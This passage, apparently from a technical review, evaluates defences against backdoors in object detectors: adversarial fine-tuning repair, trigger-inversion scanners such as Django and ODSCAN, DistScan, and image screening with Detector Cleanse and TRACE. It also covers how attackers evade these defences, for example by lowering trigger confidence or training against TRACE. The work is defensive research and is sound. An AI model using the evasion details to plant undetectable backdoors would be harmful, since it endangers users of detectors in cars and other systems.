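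| Loss maximisation, filtered | yes | 17.4 | 38.5 | 0.953 | 0.9 | 11.2 | 0.950 |
| Loss maximisation, random | no | 35.5 | 38.7 | 0.994 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 1.009 |
| Loss maximisation, random | yes | 22.5 | 37.8 | 0.982 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.994 |

After the recommended repair, nearly four in ten triggered VOC objects still disappear. A clean detector would probably miss some of these too. But the disappearance rate is between 36% and 41% for every variant, so the design choices make little difference to it.

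### What the repair terms contribute

The two repair terms work very well against misclassification, cutting the ASR in the recommended variant from 64.9% to 12.6% on VOC and from 23.9% to 1.4% on signs. Without them, the VOC detectors had a median TDR of 71.1% alongside the 64.9% ASR, which suggests that many objects got both the correct label and the attacker's. The suppression term is meant to remove the false label in such cases.

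There is little evidence that the recovery term brings back hidden objects, as it is meant to. Adding the two terms raised the disappearance ASR in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. On signs, it rose from 13.8% to 25.1% for the recommended variant. Under misclassification attacks, the median TDR fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points. Suppression may therefore account for nearly all of the benefit, but the published ablations can't confirm this because they always add or remove both terms together.

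Part of the rise in disappearance ASR may come from general damage to the detector. When Dunnett and colleagues increased λ on FCOS, clean accuracy fell and the disappearance ASR rose. They attribute this largely to the detector becoming worse at finding objects. On signs, adding the repair terms to the recommended variant lowered RmAP under the disappearance attack from 0.992 to 0.931.

Dunnett and colleagues recommend their variant because a defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal needs a repair that works against both misclassification and disappearance. By that standard, the choice is less clear than they suggest. Loss maximisation with random selection and the repair terms has the same disappearance ASR on VOC, a much lower one on signs (10.0% against 25.1%), and preserves almost all of the clean accuracy. The recommended variant is better against misclassification on VOC, with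 an ASR of 12.6% against 22.5%.

The simpler search looks like the better choice for a traffic-sign detector. Its TDR on signs is also higher, at 91.6% against 86.1% for soft-branch minimisation, whose advantage is largely limited to misclassification on VOC.

### Which model the search attacks

The search can attack either the original backdoored detector throughout or the partly repaired one as it changes. Attacking the original gave a much lower ASR and a higher TDR on FCOS and YOLOv5, but attacking the partly repaired detector worked better on DINO.

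Dunnett and colleagues attribute the first result to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. If the search attacks the updated detector, the early perturbations exploit the backdoor. As the backdoor weakens, the search finds perturbations that exploit other weaknesses instead, and training on those gradually undoes the earlier repair. The original detector always has the backdoor, so attacking it continues to produce perturbations that exploit the backdoor.

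The suggested explanations for DINO are that its transformer head may be more sensitive to perturbations or less prone to forgetting, but neither was tested. SAU may offer a compromise because it searches for perturbations that fool the original and updated models at once, but the benchmark does not include a detector version of it.

### Matching rule and frozen backbone

DINO's own matching rule caused a different problem, because it matches each object to a prediction based partly on the class score. When the search lowers the pedestrian score of one prediction, the rule may match the pedestrian to another. The next step then attacks that prediction instead, and the first one's pedestrian score can rise again.

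Dunnett and colleagues replaced this rule with one that counts every prediction whose IoU with the object's box is above 0.5. The change lowered the ASR and raised the TDR considerably, and slightly improved clean accuracy. FCOS and YOLOv5 didn't need it because they already match mainly by position.

All the main results come from detectors whose backbone stayed frozen during the repair. Freezing the backbone removed more of the backdoor on YOLOv5 and FCOS, and it also leaves the defender fewer weights to update.

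### COCO, real signs and other triggers

COCO is a harder test because it has 80 classes and the detectors start with lower accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues repaired FCOS and DINO on COCO with 1,000 clean images. *BadDet+* reports that the attacks succeeded on at least 97% of triggered objects before the repair. Afterwards, the median attack success rate was below 33% for both search methods.

The results varied more than on VOC, and the median ASR was slightly higher. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to the weaker detectors, which make many uncertain predictions even on clean images, so the search can cause an error without using the backdoor. If this explanation is right, adversarial fine-tuning will work least well on detectors that are already unreliable.

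They also tested the repaired traffic-sign detectors on photographs of real signs with physical triggers. The median TDR was similar to that with digital triggers, but recovery was very poor in more cases, possibly because of differences in lighting, viewing angle and print quality.

Their account of the ASR is hard to interpret. They describe performance on the real signs as the same or stronger, but conclude that physical triggers are at least as effective as digital ones, which would be bad for the defender. In *BadDet+*, disappearance attacks on unrepaired detectors were also weaker with real triggers, so a low ASR after the repair would be less impressive for those triggers.

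Another test used five trigger designs on FCOS and DINO. The misclassification ASR changed little between designs. The disappearance ASR varied more but stayed below 50%, and clean accuracy was stable. The repair evidently doesn't depend on the trigger being a blue square, though disappearance attacks were again harder to repair.

### Attacks outside the method's scope

The method can't handle generation attacks, because a phantom pedestrian on an empty road has no labelled box to choose and no matched predictions to repair. Dunnett and colleagues leave this for future work.

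The method is also poorly suited to scene-level attacks, since most of the changes they cause are far from the box that the search perturbs. The repair might still have some effect, because the usual detection loss on the perturbed image covers the background, but the benchmark includes no scene-level attacks.

### Settings tuned on known attacks

Dunnett and colleagues chose λ, the perturbation limit and other settings by comparing ASR, TDR and clean accuracy under BadDet and BadDet+, the same attacks they use in their main results. In their own survey of classifier defences, they object that a defender without the trigger can tune a repair to preserve accuracy but can't tell which settings remove the backdoor.

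The problem matters in practice because the best settings depend on the detector. YOLOv5 needs a λ one tenth the size of the one for FCOS and DINO, and the search should attack the original model for two of the detectors and the updated model for the third. The results don't show which settings would suit another detector, such as Faster R-CNN.

A defender could train a clean detector of the same type, plant a backdoor in it and tune the repair settings on that model. This would help only if settings that work against one attack also work against others. The results for the five triggers are mildly encouraging, but all five came from the same family of attacks.

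### Attackers who know the defence

The benchmark does not test an attacker who has adapted to the method. An attacker who controls training could include the defender's search in it and penalise any response to faint changes inside an object's box. The backdoor would then react only to the full-strength trigger. In the toy detector, t would stay at 0 until the pixel changes exceeded 8 levels, so the search would get no signal towards the trigger, and the −5 would remain. It is an open question whether an attacker could do this without weakening the backdoor or the detector.

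Wei and colleagues cite a related finding that training a classifier on poisoned data to resist adversarial perturbations can make it more vulnerable to backdoors.

A repaired network can also regain its backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) applied a retuning attack to classifiers after several repair methods had lowered their ASR, and the ASR consistently rose again. It also describes an attack that reactivates the backdoor just by querying the repaired model. Its defence, PAM, uses training to move the model further from its backdoored weights.

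*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that SAU, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning failed to resist such reactivation. PAM resisted it for some conventional attacks. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, was the only one that also resisted it for attacks designed to evade defences.

Dunnett and colleagues did not run a reactivation test on their repaired detectors. Such a test would be especially informative for a method that leaves the backbone frozen, because later training might reconnect any trigger features that the backbone still computes. A company that repairs a downloaded detector and then keeps training it on data from an outside supplier would face this risk.

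## Inspecting a detector for a backdoor before use

Repairing a detector can reduce its accuracy even if it has no backdoor, so a company that downloads many detectors would do better to inspect them first and repair only those with a backdoor.

An organisation might also discard a suspect detector. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. Their report covers the TrojAI programme, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2019. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models.

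The programme's teams mainly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast but worked best on small models and when the defender had many comparable models to learn from. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach.

### Trigger inversion in a classifier

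The defender picks a victim class and a target class c, then uses optimisation to find a small patch that makes the classifier f assign images of the victim class to c:

min over m, p of [ average over x of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), c) + β · Σ m ].

Here x is a clean image of the victim class, and p is the pattern on the patch. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pattern replaces the image there. L is the classification loss, which is low when the classifier returns c, and β sets the penalty for a large mask.

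A patch that covers most of a stop sign can make any classifier label it "speed limit 80", but in a backdoored classifier, a pattern the size of the attacker's sticker is enough. The defender therefore repeats the search for every pair of classes and looks for an unusually small patch. If most pairs need a patch of 900 pixels and one needs only 40, that pair is suspicious, and its patch gives a rough picture of the trigger. Neural Cleanse (2019) works this way, and several later methods refine it.

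### Why the search is harder in a detector

The confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS) either keep a box or delete it. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the final output unchanged, so the search for a trigger has no direction to follow. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using the raw candidate boxes, before any filtering. However, the search must then handle thousands of boxes, and the backdoor may affect only a few of them.

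*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measured this on a detector with a misclassification backdoor. Of the 84 candidates around a victim object, only about 10 responded to the real trigger. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the attack has succeeded. If the trigger raises the target-class probability of 10 candidates from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.9 and leaves the other 74 at 10⁻¹⁰, the attack succeeds, but the average loss falls only from 23.0 to 20.3.

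A search for the trigger of a disappearance backdoor can reach a low average loss without finding a patch that hides objects, because most of the candidate detections around an object may already count as background. In one detector, 85% of them did so without the trigger. In a search on another detector, the average loss fell below 0.1 while the patch still hid no objects.

The defender also doesn't know what the trigger does. It might relabel an object, hide it, shift its box to one side (which TrojAI calls a localisation attack) or create a phantom object. For every possible target class, the search would have to consider where to put the patch and where the affected box might end up. An image of 300 by 300 pixels has about two billion possible boxes.

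Attackers can make the search even harder by training the detector to respond only to the exact trigger. The trigger in one TrojAI detector was a grey triangle. Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the triangle's position and size, along with the target class, but the pattern it found rarely activated the backdoor.

A patch can also fool a detector that has no backdoor. Cheng and colleagues found a patch that made a clean TrojAI detector mistake one kind of sign for another 60% of the time. The two signs looked alike, and the patch covered part of what distinguished them. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans and warn that attackers could exploit them. A buyer who finds a patch that works therefore can't treat it as proof that someone planted a backdoor.

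### Django's weighting of vulnerable boxes

Django gives most weight to the candidates that seem about to change class. For a candidate near the victim object with target-class probability p, the loss is

−IoU · φ(p^γ; μ, σ) · ln p.

IoU is the candidate's overlap with the object's labelled box, φ is a Gaussian (bell) curve with centre μ and width σ, and γ is a fixed exponent. Candidates far below the centre are unlikely to respond to the trigger, and those far above it have already changed class.

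With γ = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, a candidate with a probability of 0.45 gets 97% of the maximum Gaussian weight, while one at 0.01 gets 5% and one at 0.95 gets 8%. The idea comes from the focal loss, but that loss emphasises the candidates a detector gets most wrong. Here, those would be the candidates the trigger does not affect.

The search starts with μ = 0.1 and σ = 2 and adjusts both values together with the trigger. At σ = 2, the curve is almost flat between 0 and 1, so all the candidates initially get similar Gaussian weights. The weighting becomes selective only as σ shrinks.

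Django also reduces the number of class pairs it searches. Backdoored detectors tend to score the target class higher than usual on victim objects, even without the trigger. Django therefore runs clean images through the detector and records the five highest-scoring classes for each candidate. It keeps a pair only if the possible target class appears often enough among them. This cut COCO's 6,320 pairs to 93 on average. Across the datasets, the shortlist included the true pair for more than 88% of the backdoored detectors, and for the rest Django searched only wrong pairs.

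### ODSCAN's smaller search space and polygon triggers

ODSCAN places its patches only on or near objects, because most triggers work only close to the object they affect. It also searches only the detector's own candidate boxes instead of all two billion boxes, because the candidates cover almost any area of interest. Cheng and colleagues checked this coverage on SSD, a one-stage detector with 8,732 candidates. Most of 100 randomly drawn areas had an IoU above 0.5 with at least one candidate.

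ODSCAN treats a shifted box as two changes of class: the candidate box on the object changes to background, and a background candidate beside it changes to the object's class. By treating background as an additional class, the same search can cover relabelled, hidden, phantom and shifted objects.

To choose which pairs to search, ODSCAN puts random patches on or near objects of each class and averages the class scores of the candidates there. It keeps the five pairs with the highest scores. In a test on 36 backdoored detectors, these five included the true pair for 35 detectors. Keeping only two pairs reduced this to 28.

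For each pair, the search pushes all the candidates near the object towards the target class for 20 rounds. For the next 10 rounds, it weights each candidate by its target-class probability, so candidates that have begun to move towards that class have the most influence. Unlike Django's weights, these weights don't fall once a candidate has changed class.

The search also has to match the shape of the trigger. ODSCAN starts from a small square, about 6% of the image's width, and cuts it with four movable lines to form a triangle, rectangle or other polygon. For each line, a pixel gets the value

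H(v) = tanh(γv)/2 + 0.5,

where v is positive on the inside of the line and negative on the outside, and γ sets how sharp the edge is. With γ = 10, H is 0.88 at v = 0.1 and 0.12 at v = −0.1. This gradual edge lets the optimisation move the lines, which a sharp edge would not. ODSCAN multiplies the four values, then multiplies the result by an ordinary mask so that it can also form less regular shapes.

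ODSCAN flags a detector only if the recovered patch succeeds on at least 60% of images with a confidence of at least 0.8. The confidence threshold is meant to exclude natural patches. In a small comparison, average confidence in the target class was 0.8 for natural patches on five clean detectors and over 0.95 for recovered triggers on five backdoored ones.

Cheng and colleagues removed each component in turn and tested the result on 12 backdoored and 12 clean detectors.

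| Version | Backdoored detectors caught | Clean detectors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full ODSCAN | 11 | 1 |
| All class pairs searched | 11 | 2 |
| No polygon shapes | 6 | 1 |
| No weighting of candidates | 9 | 1 |
| No minimum confidence | 12 | 4 |

The polygon shapes contributed most, but the attackers in TrojAI used polygon triggers, so the benefit may be smaller against triggers of other shapes. ODSCAN caught only 5 of the 12 backdoored detectors when the search square was 12% of the image's width, and 3 when it was 25%, so a defender who misjudges the trigger's size could miss most backdoors.

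### Results in the TrojAI detection rounds

TrojAI organised its research as a series of competitions. In each round, teams received example models, some with backdoors, and submitted scanners that the organisers ran on hidden models. Two rounds covered object detection. Round 10, in 2022, used two detector architectures trained on COCO, with misclassification and disappearance backdoors. Round 13, in 2023, added synthetic street scenes and aerial photographs, a third architecture, and generation and localisation attacks.

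The main score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The organisers also used cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong verdicts. Lower is better, and a scanner that gives every model a 50% chance of being backdoored scores 0.69.

| Entry | Round 10: ROC-AUC | Round 10: cross-entropy | Round 13: ROC-AUC | Round 13: cross-entropy |
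|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.212 | 0.926 | 0.283 |
| Best other entry | 0.963 | 0.168 | 0.763 | 0.585 |

The best earlier inversion method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.763 on round 13, and the best weight analysis reached 0.694. ODSCAN was the only entry to meet that round's goal of a cross-entropy below 0.34. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the winner of round 10 combined inversion with a classifier trained on the example models. Such classification is easier when all the models share one dataset and two architectures.

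For round 10, Reese and colleagues list a ROC-AUC of 0.96 and a cross-entropy of 0.17 under Purdue, where most of ODSCAN's developers work. Cheng and colleagues give the same figures for the best other entry, so that entry may have come from another team with Purdue members.

Cheng and colleagues also adapted four inversion methods from image classification and ran them on the example detectors from both rounds.

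| Scanner | Backdoored detectors caught (%) | Clean detectors flagged (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 34.9 | 19.9 | 58.1 |
| Tabor | 31.8 | 9.6 | 61.9 |
| Pixel | 17.8 | 7.4 | 56.2 |
| ABS (not run on DETR) | 34.2 | 14.2 | 60.7 |
| ODSCAN | 95.4 | 5.9 | 94.7 |

ODSCAN's thresholds came from the example models, so its scores on the hidden models are stronger evidence than this table.

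The 5.9% false alarm rate matters when few detectors have a backdoor. If a company scans 100 detectors and five have one, ODSCAN would flag nearly all five, plus five or six clean ones, so about half of the flagged detectors would be clean. The company would still have to repair only about ten detectors instead of 100.

Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 example detectors from the two rounds. The only backdoors included were those that cause misclassification or disappearance. Django's ROC-AUC was between 0.875 and 1.00 across the six combinations of dataset and architecture, while Neural Cleanse scored between 0.53 and 0.70, even with Django's shortlist of pairs. Some of these groups were small, including the aerial photographs on which Django scored 1.00, where there were only 24 detectors, eight of them backdoored, across two architectures.

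### Backdoors that trigger inversion misses

An attacker can train the backdoor to produce only moderate confidence. Django caught detectors trained to report the target class at a confidence of 0.8 or 0.6 but failed at 0.51. Lower confidence also makes the attack less useful. When Shen and colleagues counted only boxes scoring above 0.8, the trigger in the 0.51 detector succeeded 4% of the time.

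As the attacker lowered the target confidence from 1.0 to 0.51, the confidence of the triggers ODSCAN recovered fell from 0.99 to 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50. The last three values are below ODSCAN's minimum of 0.8, so those detectors would pass as clean. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe ODSCAN as robust to this attack, because the recovered triggers still produced far more confidence than patches on a clean detector. A lower minimum would catch the three detectors, but natural patches would also meet it more often.

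Scanning can also fail on triggers that cover the whole image. When Cheng and colleagues planted a pattern of scattered pixels, ODSCAN recovered a patch that worked only 10% of the time. It found an effective trigger once they removed the polygon constraint, so a defender with enough time could run ODSCAN both with and without it.

ODSCAN caught 39 of 40 detectors whose backdoor was triggered by two particular kinds of object appearing in the same image. It could do this because a patch that resembles one of the objects can substitute for it. This may not work if the arrangement of the objects matters, as with the person under an umbrella in *CIS-BA*, a backdoor that Django missed.

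The shortlist of class pairs can also miss the target class. In one detector with a generation backdoor, none of the 30 random patches per class resembled the trigger closely enough to expose the target class, but one of 500 did.

The evidence on scene-level attacks conflicts. Cheng and colleagues found that ODSCAN caught 29 of 30 detectors with BadDet's global misclassification backdoor. When Wang and colleagues tested it on 216 detectors with global misclassification, SPONGE or BLINDING backdoors, it caught none. SPONGE and BLINDING have no specific pair of victim and target classes for ODSCAN to find, but this doesn't explain the different results for global misclassification.

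The settings may explain this result better than a restriction to solid-colour patches, which Wang and colleagues partly blame. They used the published settings, which suit TrojAI's triggers, on detectors whose triggers varied in pattern, size and position. The formula in *ODSCAN* lets every pixel have its own colour, and Cheng and colleagues recovered a trigger that looked like a traffic sign when they supplied the target class.

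### DistScan: comparing predictions with the training data

Wang and colleagues' own scanner, DistScan (August 2026), doesn't search for a trigger. It measures how far a detector's raw predictions on clean images have shifted from the class frequencies of its training data. The scan has five steps:

1. Run clean images through the detector and collect its class predictions before NMS.
2. Discard predictions with a confidence below 0.0005.
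3. Count the remaining predictions for each class and divide by the total, which gives the distribution B.
4. Do the same with the number of labelled objects of each class in the training data, which gives R.
5. Flag the detector if the Jensen-Shannon divergence between B and R exceeds a threshold τ.

The divergence is

JS(B, R) = ½ Σ B ln(B/M) + ½ Σ R ln(R/M), where M = (B + R)/2,

and the sums run over the classes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it stays finite when a class is missing from one distribution.

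The next table gives an invented example with three classes. The backdoor in the last column turns objects into pedestrians.

| | Training data | Clean detector | Backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Car | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Stop sign | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Divergence from training data | – | 0.0002 | 0.051 |

With τ at 0.01, DistScan would flag only the backdoored detector.

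The direction of the shift also gives some information about the type of attack. Wang and colleagues found that misclassification and generation backdoors increased the share of the target class, while BadDet's disappearance backdoor reduced the share of the class it hides. SPONGE and BLINDING shifted the shares of many classes at once. A defender could use this information to choose a repair.

The main experiments used 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors trained on PASCAL VOC or COCO. Of these, 72 were clean and 216 had one of the three scene-level backdoors. DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%. It caught the fewest backdoored detectors in three combinations of attack, dataset and architecture, finding 15 of 18 in each.

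Wang and colleagues report that DistScan beat the best applicable baseline by 27.32 points. This figure matches the results on Faster R-CNN alone, where DistScan averaged 95.8% and the method of Zhang, Liang and Li, which looks for disagreement between the detector's two modules, averaged 68.5%. On YOLOv5, ODSCAN was the only baseline that could run, and its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

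Wang and colleagues kept only backdoored detectors whose mAP on triggered images was below 5%, so these attacks were very strong. They also tested 360 further detectors on PASCAL VOC, adding BadDet's attacks on individual objects and two more architectures, YOLOv8 and DETR. DistScan again did best, with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.87, against 0.73 for the module comparison and 0.58 for ODSCAN. But it would miss more of these backdoors or raise more false alarms than in the earlier tests.

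### Choosing DistScan's threshold

For each method, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same detectors they were testing. A buyer can't do this without already knowing which detectors have backdoors, so the 96.99% accuracy is probably too optimistic for practical use. The ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and in the main experiments it ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.

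Wang and colleagues also validated a procedure that sets the threshold using only clean detectors, so a defender doesn't need backdoored examples. The main results suggest why this can work. In 11 of the 12 combinations, none of the 18 clean detectors exceeded the chosen threshold, so a threshold just above the highest clean score would have caught the same backdoored detectors. With 18 clean scores, such a threshold would falsely flag about 1 in 19 new clean detectors trained in the same way, or roughly 5%.

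The buyer would still need several trustworthy detectors of the same type for comparison. The clean detectors in the experiments differed only in learning rate, batch size and random seed. Giving rare classes extra weight during training might produce a clean detector whose predictions don't follow the class counts.

Other settings matter as much as τ. On Faster R-CNN with COCO, raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the average accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. DistScan also needs crops of single objects for Faster R-CNN, because that detector's classification head learns from individual regions. With randomly chosen whole images, accuracy on COCO was 68.5%. For YOLOv5, DistScan works better with whole images. Wang and colleagues also compared these settings on the same detectors, so a buyer with a different architecture can't be sure which to use.

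An attacker who knows about DistScan could add a training penalty that keeps predictions on clean images close to the class frequencies. The main experiments don't include such an attacker.

### Repairing a detector with the recovered trigger

Trigger inversion gives the defender images with an approximate trigger, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Cheng and colleagues put the triggers ODSCAN recovered on clean images, kept the correct boxes and labels, and fine-tuned the backdoored detectors on them. They tried this on SSD and Faster R-CNN detectors for five classes of traffic sign.

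Fine-tuning with the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero for misclassification, generation and localisation backdoors, while mAP on clean images stayed high. Fine-tuning without the triggers worked only against localisation backdoors. The method is especially useful against generation backdoors because the adversarial fine-tuning method of Dunnett and colleagues can't repair them.

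The experiment was small, however, and didn't include disappearance backdoors. Cheng and colleagues also don't report how many triggered signs the repaired detectors identified correctly, so the detectors may have missed some of these signs despite the low ASR for misclassification. The repair depends on recovering a trigger close to the real one. DistScan recovers no trigger, so a buyer who relies on it would have to use another repair method or discard the detector.

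## Screening images for triggers while the detector runs

A customer of an online detection service can't repair the detector and usually can't inspect it, so the remaining option is to check each image for a trigger before acting on the detections. This leaves the backdoor in the model, and the defence depends on noticing attempts to use it.

### Detector Cleanse

Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse alongside the BadDet attacks. It relies on a trigger having much the same effect whatever surrounds it. If a defender blends part of a dog into a picture of a car, a detector should become less sure that it sees a car. But if a sticker makes the detector report the car as a person, it should keep reporting a person with high confidence. The method has five steps:

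1. Cut 100 samples out of labelled objects in clean images.
2. Run the detector on the incoming image and take each predicted box.
3. Blend each of the 100 samples into the box in turn and record the class probabilities.
4. Compute the entropy of each result, −Σ p ln p, and average the 100 values.
5. Flag the image if the average for any box is outside the range m ± Δ, and report that box as the trigger's likely position.

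Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. The next table gives invented probabilities for three classes, with m = 0.51 and Δ = 0.3, so the normal range is 0.21 to 0.81.

| Box after blending | Car | Person | Dog | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean car | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 | passes |
| Car with a misclassification trigger | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.06 | flagged, too low |
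| Pedestrian with a disappearance trigger | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.08 | flagged, too high |

Chan and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse with Faster R-CNN on 500 clean and 500 triggered images from PASCAL VOC. It correctly classified images as clean or triggered 91.0% of the time for generation attacks, 88.6% for misclassification, 87.3% for disappearance and 82.6% for global misclassification.

The error rates behind these figures are ambiguous. For generation attacks, Chan and colleagues report that 4.1% of triggered images passed and that the method flagged 4.9% of clean ones. With equal numbers of triggered and clean images, those rates would give an accuracy of 95.5%, but the reported accuracy is 91.0%. The reported accuracy is correct only if both rates are shares of all 1,000 images, in which case the method missed 8.2% of triggered images and flagged 9.8% of clean ones. The other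 complete rows of results have the same problem.

In principle, the method should work best against generation and misclassification attacks, which leave a box with suspiciously high confidence to test. Disappearance attacks are harder to detect because a successful one leaves no box in the final output. The method can measure the high entropy in the table's last row only if the detector still returns a low-scoring box for the pedestrian, and some services hide such boxes. The method also needs the probabilities of all classes, but many services return only the top label and its score.

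Detector Cleanse seems to require less knowledge of the attack than Zhang and colleagues, the developers of TRACE, claim. The expected direction of the change differs between attacks, but the rule flags changes in either direction and doesn't require the defender to know the target class. Their own *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"* describes running Detector Cleanse with a single range for all attacks.

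Their other criticism, that it detects poorly, has more support. They rebuilt the method from its description because no official code was available, and their version averaged a ROC-AUC of only 0.63 to 0.66, depending on the detector and dataset. They did not repeat the original combination of Faster R-CNN and PASCAL VOC, so differences in set-up or implementation may explain part of the gap.

### How TRACE changes the background

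Zhang and colleagues designed TRACE to look for two signs of a trigger, one for objects that falsely appear and one for objects that vanish.

The first sign of a trigger is that the detector's confidence barely changes with the background. Detectors use context to recognise objects, so their confidence in a real car changes when the scene behind it changes, whereas a trigger that produces a phantom person works almost equally well anywhere. TRACE blends about 30 public background pictures into the incoming image, one at a time, at around 15% opacity, and measures the variance of each object's confidence across the blended images. In one example with 50 backgrounds, the variance for a trigger was just 0.008.

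The detector's confidence in some harmless objects also stays steady. A stop sign, for example, is always red and eight-sided, and detectors recognise it with little help from context. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its reported class and ignores it if the two look similar enough. The lowest variance among the remaining objects becomes the image's background variance, V.

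### How TRACE changes the foreground

TRACE's second test pastes a small stop sign at many random positions in the image, because a pedestrian hidden by a trigger has no confidence score to track. On a clean image, the detector recognises the sign almost everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply, because the trigger also suppresses detections around it. When the sign completely covers the trigger, the detector recognises the sign normally again and may also detect the hidden pedestrian.

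TRACE measures how abruptly the sign's confidence changes between positions and whether new objects appear. The variance of this measure is V(foreground). The two signs then form one score:

T = σ(V(foreground)) − σ(V), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

The defender flags the image if T exceeds a threshold γ. Since σ always rises with v, with γ = 0 the defender flags an image exactly when the foreground variance exceeds the background variance. The following values are invented, except for the trigger's background variance of 0.008.

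| Image | V(foreground) | V | T | Result at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean street | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.0075 | passes |
| Phantom person | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | flagged |
| Vanished pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0150 | flagged |

Zhang and colleagues treat misclassification as a combination of both effects, because the true object vanishes and a false one appears in its place. TRACE became worse at detecting misclassification when they removed either test or the comparison with reference pictures.

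### TRACE's results and the 30% gain

Zhang and colleagues report results for 42 backdoored detectors. The seven attacks were the four from BadDet, UBA, the BLINDING attack from *Detector Collapse*, and a clean-image attack triggered when two ordinary objects appear together. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over all seven.

| Detector | Dataset | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | COCO | 0.900 | 0.657 |
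| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.849 | 0.633 |
| DETR | COCO | 0.824 | 0.635 |
| YOLOv5 | PASCAL VOC | 0.895 | 0.649 |
| DETR | PASCAL VOC | 0.818 | 0.628 |
| YOLOv5 | synthetic traffic signs | 0.914 | 0.651 |

Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that TRACE improves ROC-AUC by 30% over the best earlier defences. In the body of the paper, they instead report an improvement of about 30% in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and name Detector Cleanse as the baseline. The table supports the abstract if the 30% is a relative gain, since TRACE's ROC-AUC is 30 to 40% higher than Detector Cleanse's. The absolute gain is 0.19 to 0.26, which is easier to interpret because guessing already scores 0.5. Both figures compare TRACE with a rebuilt version of a weak competitor.

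The clean-image attack was the hardest for TRACE to detect overall, with a ROC-AUC between 0.75 and 0.85. Its trigger consists of real objects, so the detector's confidence in them depends on context, as it normally does. TRACE did much better against BLINDING, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.94 on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

All seven attacks had a success rate above 90%. Zhang and colleagues chose such attacks because they reasoned that a failed attack isn't worth detecting. Their results therefore don't show how well TRACE would work on a repaired detector whose backdoor still succeeds a third of the time.

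### An attacker who trains against TRACE

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and controls training. This attacker adds a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes the two variances on triggered images towards their values on clean images.

| λ | Generation: ROC-AUC | Generation: ASR (%) | Disappearance: ROC-AUC | Disappearance: ASR (%) | Misclassification: ROC-AUC | Misclassification: ASR (%) |
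|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.942 | 97.5 | 0.851 | 89.3 | 0.929 | 94.7 |
| 0.00005 | 0.879 | 94.4 | 0.794 | 84.1 | 0.886 | 93.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.747 | 84.3 | 0.576 | 75.2 | 0.702 | 81.0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.620 | 73.3 | 0.594 | 58.3 | 0.614 | 68.1 |

The table doesn't really support their conclusion that TRACE resists such attacks because evading it makes them much less successful. At λ = 0.0001, the disappearance attack still hid objects 75% of the time, and TRACE did little better than guessing. Most attackers would accept that trade. The test does show that evasion makes the attack less successful, and an attacker who can only poison data has no direct way to add the penalty.

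### Does TRACE search separately for each attack?

In their fine-tuning paper, Dunnett and colleagues object that TRACE relies on "two independent and expensive search procedures", one for misclassification and one for disappearance. They argue that running both on every image would take too much computation to be practical, even if detection were perfect.

TRACE needs two sets of detector runs for every image because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and Zhang and colleagues list the added time as a limitation. One set tests for objects that appear and the other for objects that vanish, though misclassification involves both. Both tests feed into a single score with a single threshold, so Zhang and colleagues succeeded in their aim of avoiding a separate detection rule for each attack.

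"Search" is also a loose description, since TRACE makes a fixed number of random changes without optimising them. Whether it is too slow depends on the application, as a company checking archived photographs can wait much longer than a moving car can. Dunnett and colleagues give no measurements to support the objection, and they explicitly left TRACE out of their tests in *BadDet+*.

### What a flagged image is worth

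Unlike repair, screening needs no access to the detector's weights and no retraining, so it can't reduce the detector's underlying accuracy. It also covers generation and scene-level attacks, which the adversarial fine-tuning method doesn't. But screening has to work on every image for as long as the detector is in use, whereas a repair is finished once the new weights are in place.

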